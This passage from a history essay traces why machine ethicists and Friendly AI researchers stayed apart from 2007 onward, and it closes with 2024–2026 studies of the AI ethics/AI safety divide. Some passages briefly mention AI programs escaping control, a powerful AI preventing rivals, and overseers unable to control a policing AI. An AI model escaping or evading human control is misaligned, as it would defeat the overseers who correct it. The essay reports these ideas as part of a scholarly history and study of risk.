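Wallach had mentioned review boards for robotics in his 2008 talk, but their purpose was to protect robots that might one day feel pain. He thought such boards were a long way off. Yampolskiy and Fox shared the concern about suffering, but they mainly wanted to protect people. Their boards would have had the power to stop a project, which Wallach's monitoring body lacked.

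The boards also had weaknesses. University researchers accept review partly because they can lose grants if they don't, but a company spending its own money has no such reason. The boards would also have had to recognise dangerous research from a proposal. Yampolskiy and Fox gave spellchecking as an example of narrow AI that was certainly ethical. Large language models grew out of a similarly modest task, predicting the next word of a text, and a board might well have approved an early proposal for one as narrow. Researchers discovered how general the method was by making the models larger. A board would therefore have needed to review projects again as they grew, much as Wallach wanted someone to watch for dangerous thresholds.

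Yampolskiy and Fox also said little about who would own a safe machine. They quoted the Unabomber's warning about dependence on machines, the same text Joy had used, but left out the part about a small elite keeping control of the machines. They replied that a superintelligence with the right goals would remain a tool for humanity's benefit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a smaller version of the problem, in which an official who can override an AI will be blamed if the override goes wrong, and so has a career incentive to let the AI decide. A review board could face the same temptation if it relied on an AI system to assess whether a project was safe.

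## Why the two communities stayed apart

In 2011 Allen and Wallach encouraged Friendly AI researchers to collaborate with machine ethicists. Wallach had spoken at a Singularity Institute conference four years earlier, yet the two groups did little together.

People on the Friendly AI side saw the same gap. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for coping with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn many kinds of task, including ones nobody designed it for. They observed that two separate communities were studying how machines could make moral decisions, one concentrating on AGI and the other mostly on uses of existing AI. They cited machine ethicists only where the work seemed relevant to AGI, and they left out most of the writing on military robots, where machine ethicists had made some of their most specific proposals for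 limits.

Early versions of the machine ethics entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on giving AI the right goals, called the two fields "presently disjoint" and mentioned informal efforts to bridge the gap. One obstacle they gave was that some machine ethicists believed in moral universalism, the view that certain moral truths hold for everyone. The entry did not explain why this mattered. Presumably a universalist may expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover moral truths and act on them, while Friendly AI writers thought a machine could be extremely intelligent and still not care about people. The entry also predicted that more machine ethicists would turn to AGI as superintelligence came closer. An editor later removed the passage.

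### Points of contact

The Singularity Institute held its second Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600. Wallach gave a talk called "The Road to Singularity". It had been announced in *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty* by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in transhumanism, the movement to enhance human abilities through technology. The talk's subtitle mentioned "technological thresholds", by which Wallach probably meant obstacles that engineers would first have to overcome, rather than the danger points that his monitoring body would later watch for. He then sat on a panel with Barney Pell, who ran a search company, and Sam Adams, an IBM engineer who had tried to build an AI with the abilities of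 a three-year-old.

Wallach also treated the two subjects as one. His slides of May 2013 list "Friendly AI" beside machine ethics, machine morality and roboethics as names for the field that he and Allen had mapped. The University of Waterloo's notice for a later talk, *A dangerous master*, includes "Friendly AI" in a similar list. These lists show his goodwill toward the other side, but they aren't evidence that the two sides worked together. Among the Friendly AI writers, Muehlhauser and Helm called their own project machine ethics, while Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to replace machine ethics with a new science of safety engineering.

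In 2012 Steve Torrance, a philosopher who doubted that ordinary machines could ever be sentient, wrote that the singularity literature "perhaps does a service" by drawing attention to how intelligent and independent machines might become, and that this made work on machine ethics more urgent. That same year James Moor, whose four kinds of ethical agent had shaped machine ethics, co-edited the book in which Muehlhauser and Helm criticized the field.

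These contacts were talks, book chapters and kind remarks. They show that members of the two groups knew of each other's work and could get a hearing, so ignorance or outright hostility cannot explain the separation.

### How soon the machines would come

Differing forecasts are the best-documented explanation, because Allen and Wallach themselves distinguished their field from people with radical expectations of superhuman machines. Some forecasts at the 2007 summit were radical. According to Bailey, Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, thought AIs would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. Ray Kurzweil expected them before 2030. No machine of the kind Voss meant had arrived by 2017, so philosophers had some reason not to plan around his forecast.

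However, the people at the summit disagreed among themselves about as much as the two communities did. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the keynote. Corwin (2007) recounts in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that Brooks expected a long period of gradual change instead of a single event. Brooks thought AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to build a Boeing 747 by accident in the back yard, and wondered whether people were clever enough to build the sort of AI that others at the summit had in mind. If Brooks and Voss could speak at the same summit, different forecasts alone need not have kept Allen's and Yudkowsky's groups apart.

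A forecast also does not settle when to start work:

latest safe start = years until the machine arrives − years the research will take

In a hypothetical example, someone who expects the machine in 50 years and thinks the research will take 40 has to start within ten years, while someone who expects it in 20 years but thinks the research will take five can wait for 15. Besides dates, the two communities disagreed about whether anyone could do useful research on a superintelligence's goals before knowing how to build one. Shulman and his colleagues thought this was possible, but Allen and Wallach doubted it.

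### Conferences, funders and careers

Machine ethicists mostly worked in universities. The National Science Foundation paid for the Andersons' first prototypes, and researchers in the field published in engineering magazines, philosophy journals and conference proceedings. In July 2012, for instance, two learned societies organised a congress in Birmingham, England, that included a symposium on AI, ethics and moral responsibility. Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012) edited the symposium's papers as *The Machine Question*.

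The Friendly AI community developed elsewhere. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI as a threat to human existence, places much of the 2000s discussion in online communities and new research centres. The announcement *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* went out on SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence. The Singularity Institute depended on private donors, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who spoke at the summit.

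These arrangements could have kept people apart, though this is inferred from the incentives on each side. A young philosopher needed articles that referees would accept, and referees in machine ethics wanted to see a theory or a prototype. Yudkowsky's career did not depend on a university post, so he could publish book-length work on his institute's website without satisfying any referee. His readers were also the people most likely to donate. The closest to a documented case of a referee keeping the subjects apart is the AAAI symposium's rejection of Hibbard's paper in 2005, and it is unclear what the reviewers objected to.

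Academic venues were open to the Singularity Institute's researchers at least some of the time, which counts against the explanation. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton presented their criticism of machine ethics at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo in 2009. That year Shulman also spoke about arms control and intelligence explosions at the conference's European counterpart. Machine ethicists attended these meetings, and the international association behind them co-organised the Birmingham congress.

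Different venues probably do more to explain why the separation lasted than why it began. Once each group had its own conferences, readers and funding, neither needed the other's approval to continue.

### Who had to act

Wallach wanted professional bodies, companies and governments to share the work of overseeing machines. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide everything may care much more about which team builds it than about shared oversight. If the two communities disagreed on this, they would also have disagreed about the purpose of research.

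Before the first Singularity Summit, in May 2006, Hibbard posted an email online about the choice of speakers. *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) complained that none of them seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines. It asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directed IEET. Hibbard also wrote that Yudkowsky was clear about his "contempt for any regulation", and that the Singularity Institute appeared to intend to build the first AI, a friendly one that would take over the world before governments had time to react. He thought this very unlikely to work.

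Hibbard was a critic and a rival theorist, so his description needs checking against what Yudkowsky wrote. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky compared strategies for reducing risk by how many people would have to cooperate. He thought strategies that needed everyone would fail, but those that needed a majority could work if a movement had decades to win over the public. A local strategy needed only one group with enough talent and money. Building a friendly AI first might qualify, if that AI became powerful enough to prevent dangerous rivals. This was a judgement about what could work in the time available rather than contempt, but it did give the decisive role to a small team.

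Yudkowsky's later change of mind fits this reading. He saw little need for regulators while he thought his own institute might solve the problem. By March 2023 he no longer expected anyone to build a friendly AI in time, and he called for governments to stop the training of large AI systems worldwide.

The organisers did invite Hughes to the second summit, the one at which Wallach spoke. Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, told the audience that his background was in bioethics, politics and public policy, and joked that he had just heard some of them hated that. He agreed with the Friendly AI researchers that AGI was likely and dangerous, but he thought governments had to deal with it too. He suggested several models that already existed:

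- A driver needs a licence, so the user of an AI as dangerous as a car might need one as well.
- Only governments may own nuclear weapons, and perhaps only they should own the most powerful AIs.
- Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, about 40 countries restrict trade in weapons and in some software and supercomputers.
- The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its money, by Hughes's figure, on studying ethical, legal and social questions. Wallach would ask for twice that share for AI in 2016.

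Hughes also wanted singularity enthusiasts to talk to computer security experts. His example was the Storm worm, malicious software that had reportedly taken over up to two million computers. When researchers repeatedly tried to download it for study, the infected machines flooded them with traffic. Hughes thought the people fighting Storm should also prepare for more capable programs that escaped control, but he had found very few who were thinking about it. He acknowledged that a police force for AI would probably need powerful AI itself, which its officers might not be able to control reliably.

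He contrasted this sort of policy work with "magical thinking" about "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" who would solve all the world's problems. He made the jibe to the Singularity Institute's own audience, and it shows that people were arguing at the time about who had to act.

Bailey, who wrote for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, listened to Hughes and drew the opposite conclusion. He objected that governments can behave like psychopaths themselves, and he doubted that anyone could permanently stop a determined person from building an AI in secret. If no one could, he argued, everyone should support the Singularity Institute's effort to build a friendly AI first. His second point is a serious objection to licensing, but also to relying on one well-meaning team, because a secret project that could evade the police might also finish before that team did.

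Some people wanted neither regulators nor a small team to have the main role. At the same summit, the futurist Jamais Cascio argued for open-source development of greater-than-human AI (IEET, *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity*, 2007). The table compares his answer with three others from the discussions of 2006 and 2007.

| Person | Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jamais Cascio | Develop the technology in the open, where anybody can take part | People with bad aims can take part too |
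| J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer | Let outsiders inspect an AI's source code, much as auditors inspect a company's books | Somebody has to be able to understand the code |
| Ray Kurzweil | Regulate biotechnology and nanotechnology, but expect a superior intelligence to get round any technical control | He trusted AI to share human values because it would be part of us, and Hibbard replied that some people's values cause much misery |
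| Bill McKibben, an environmental writer | Ban all the radical new technologies | Every government would have to agree |

The argument continued in July 2009, when IEET's Mike Treder wrote about the coming fourth summit in *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009). He accused some enthusiasts of technocracy, the belief that a few very clever people should settle the big questions. He thought they implied that democratic meddling and "pesky government regulation" would only slow them down, and he said it was naive to claim that they alone could make a superintelligence friendly.

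Readers argued about this in the comments below the article. One pointed out that Treder relied on a definition Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned. Hughes wrote that the vast majority of singularity fans dismissed public policy as a way to reduce the risk. He made an exception for Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, who accepted that global regulation and even bans could be justified to prevent the end of intelligent life. Anissimov answered that most of the institute's supporters did not oppose all regulation, and cited Shulman's talk on arms control. Neither man offered a survey, and they were describing different groups, since Anissimov meant the institute's circle and Hughes meant everyone who had picked up the idea from Kurzweil's books.

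The dispute is well documented, but its effect on the machine ethicists is inference. Some people close to the Singularity Institute did want outside control, as Yampolskiy and Fox's review boards and Shulman's interest in arms control show. The Andersons and many of their colleagues focused mostly on the machine's principles and said little about regulators. The dispute therefore cannot explain the distance between the Andersons and the institute, but it helps explain why Wallach's proposals for institutions attracted little interest among people who thought one team's success or failure would decide the outcome.

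By 2012 relations with at least one advocate of regulation had improved. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) is a published exchange that Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, opened by noting how much the two agreed on.

### The risk of looking foolish

Academics might also have avoided the Friendly AI community for fear of ridicule. Treder, who called himself a transhumanist, warned that singularity enthusiasts invited mockery because their hopes resembled those of Christians awaiting the end of the world. Critics already called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds". Hughes had said at the summit that he wanted to bring his own movement in from "the futurist fringes" so that it could influence policy.

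The sharpest remark came from the biologist Athena Andreadis, who wrote in the discussion of Treder's article that for her to speak at the summit would be like an astronomer appearing at an astrologers' convention. Her main other complaint was that the organisers invited hardly any women, and she also thought little of the meeting's biology. The philosopher David Chalmers remarked in 2010 that academics had largely ignored the singularity, and he suspected that this was partly because the idea seemed speculative.

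Chalmers is also evidence that an academic could keep his standing despite the association. He spoke at the 2009 summit, and the long journal article on the singularity that resulted drew more than 20 commentaries from other scholars. Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke in 2007 along with Brooks and Wallach. Corwin found that meeting "academic" in feel and its speakers serious and civil. Wallach kept his position at Yale while he was a fellow of IEET, which employed people who openly called themselves transhumanists.

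Such associations are less risky for established people than for graduate students, so these cases do not rule out harm to junior researchers. But Andreadis was not a machine ethicist, and no machine ethicist is on record as staying away to protect a reputation. This explanation has the weakest support of the four. A related motive may have mattered more. The Andersons hoped that their work would calm the public and preserve support for AI research, and an alliance with people who warned of human extinction would have done little to help with either.

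### The later divide between AI ethics and AI safety

A similar division exists today under other names. AI ethics mostly studies harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination by face-recognition software, while AI safety mostly tries to keep very capable systems from causing catastrophes or escaping control. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in November 2022 that he had until recently thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

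Three recent studies measured the divide. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-authorships were between researchers from the same side. If two groups of about this size chose partners at random, the figure would be around 50%.

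The number needs some care. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. These rates imply about 2.77 collaborations inside safety and 2.14 inside ethics for each one that crosses the divide, so

share within a group = (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The calculation works only with two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out or to have assigned each to one side. A single stray keyword can make an author mixed, so many of them may not really work in both fields. Still, 83.1% probably overstates the gap.

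They also warn that contact depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this dependence is normal for scientific networks and not due to the divide. Stronger evidence of the divide is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with an expected 21.5%.

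Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how 3,555 ethics and safety papers treat the other field. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other side's positions and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. On these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Most of these papers simply did not mention the other field, which was true of three quarters of all ethics papers and 60% of all safety papers. The omission is often reasonable, because a paper on how robots can explore a room safely has little need to discuss discrimination. Only 32 papers, most of them from ethics, attacked the other side's whole approach, and 59 made a serious attempt to join the two. The study therefore offers strong evidence of separate work but not of the mutual contempt that Aaronson described.

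In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Only AI safety clearly descends from one of the earlier communities, so this split may not be the old separation on a larger scale. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, while Silva traces it to research that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. Neither account includes Wallach, Allen or the Andersons. The studies could not have tested statistically for a link between machine ethics and AI ethics, because none of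 them covers ethics papers from before 2018.

Machine ethicists wanted to know how a machine could make good moral decisions, whereas most AI ethics researchers ask whom a system harms and who profits from it. The machine ethicists' question is now more common in work that joins AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 31% of the papers joining the two fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that didn't join them.

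The two divides may still share a cause, because separate conferences and referees can keep researchers apart whatever their subject. Roytburg and Miller want mixed review panels for this reason. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, that large conferences create separate tracks and reviewer pools for different kinds of work on making AI do what people want. Authors would get referees who understand their work, but they would have even less reason to write for anyone else.
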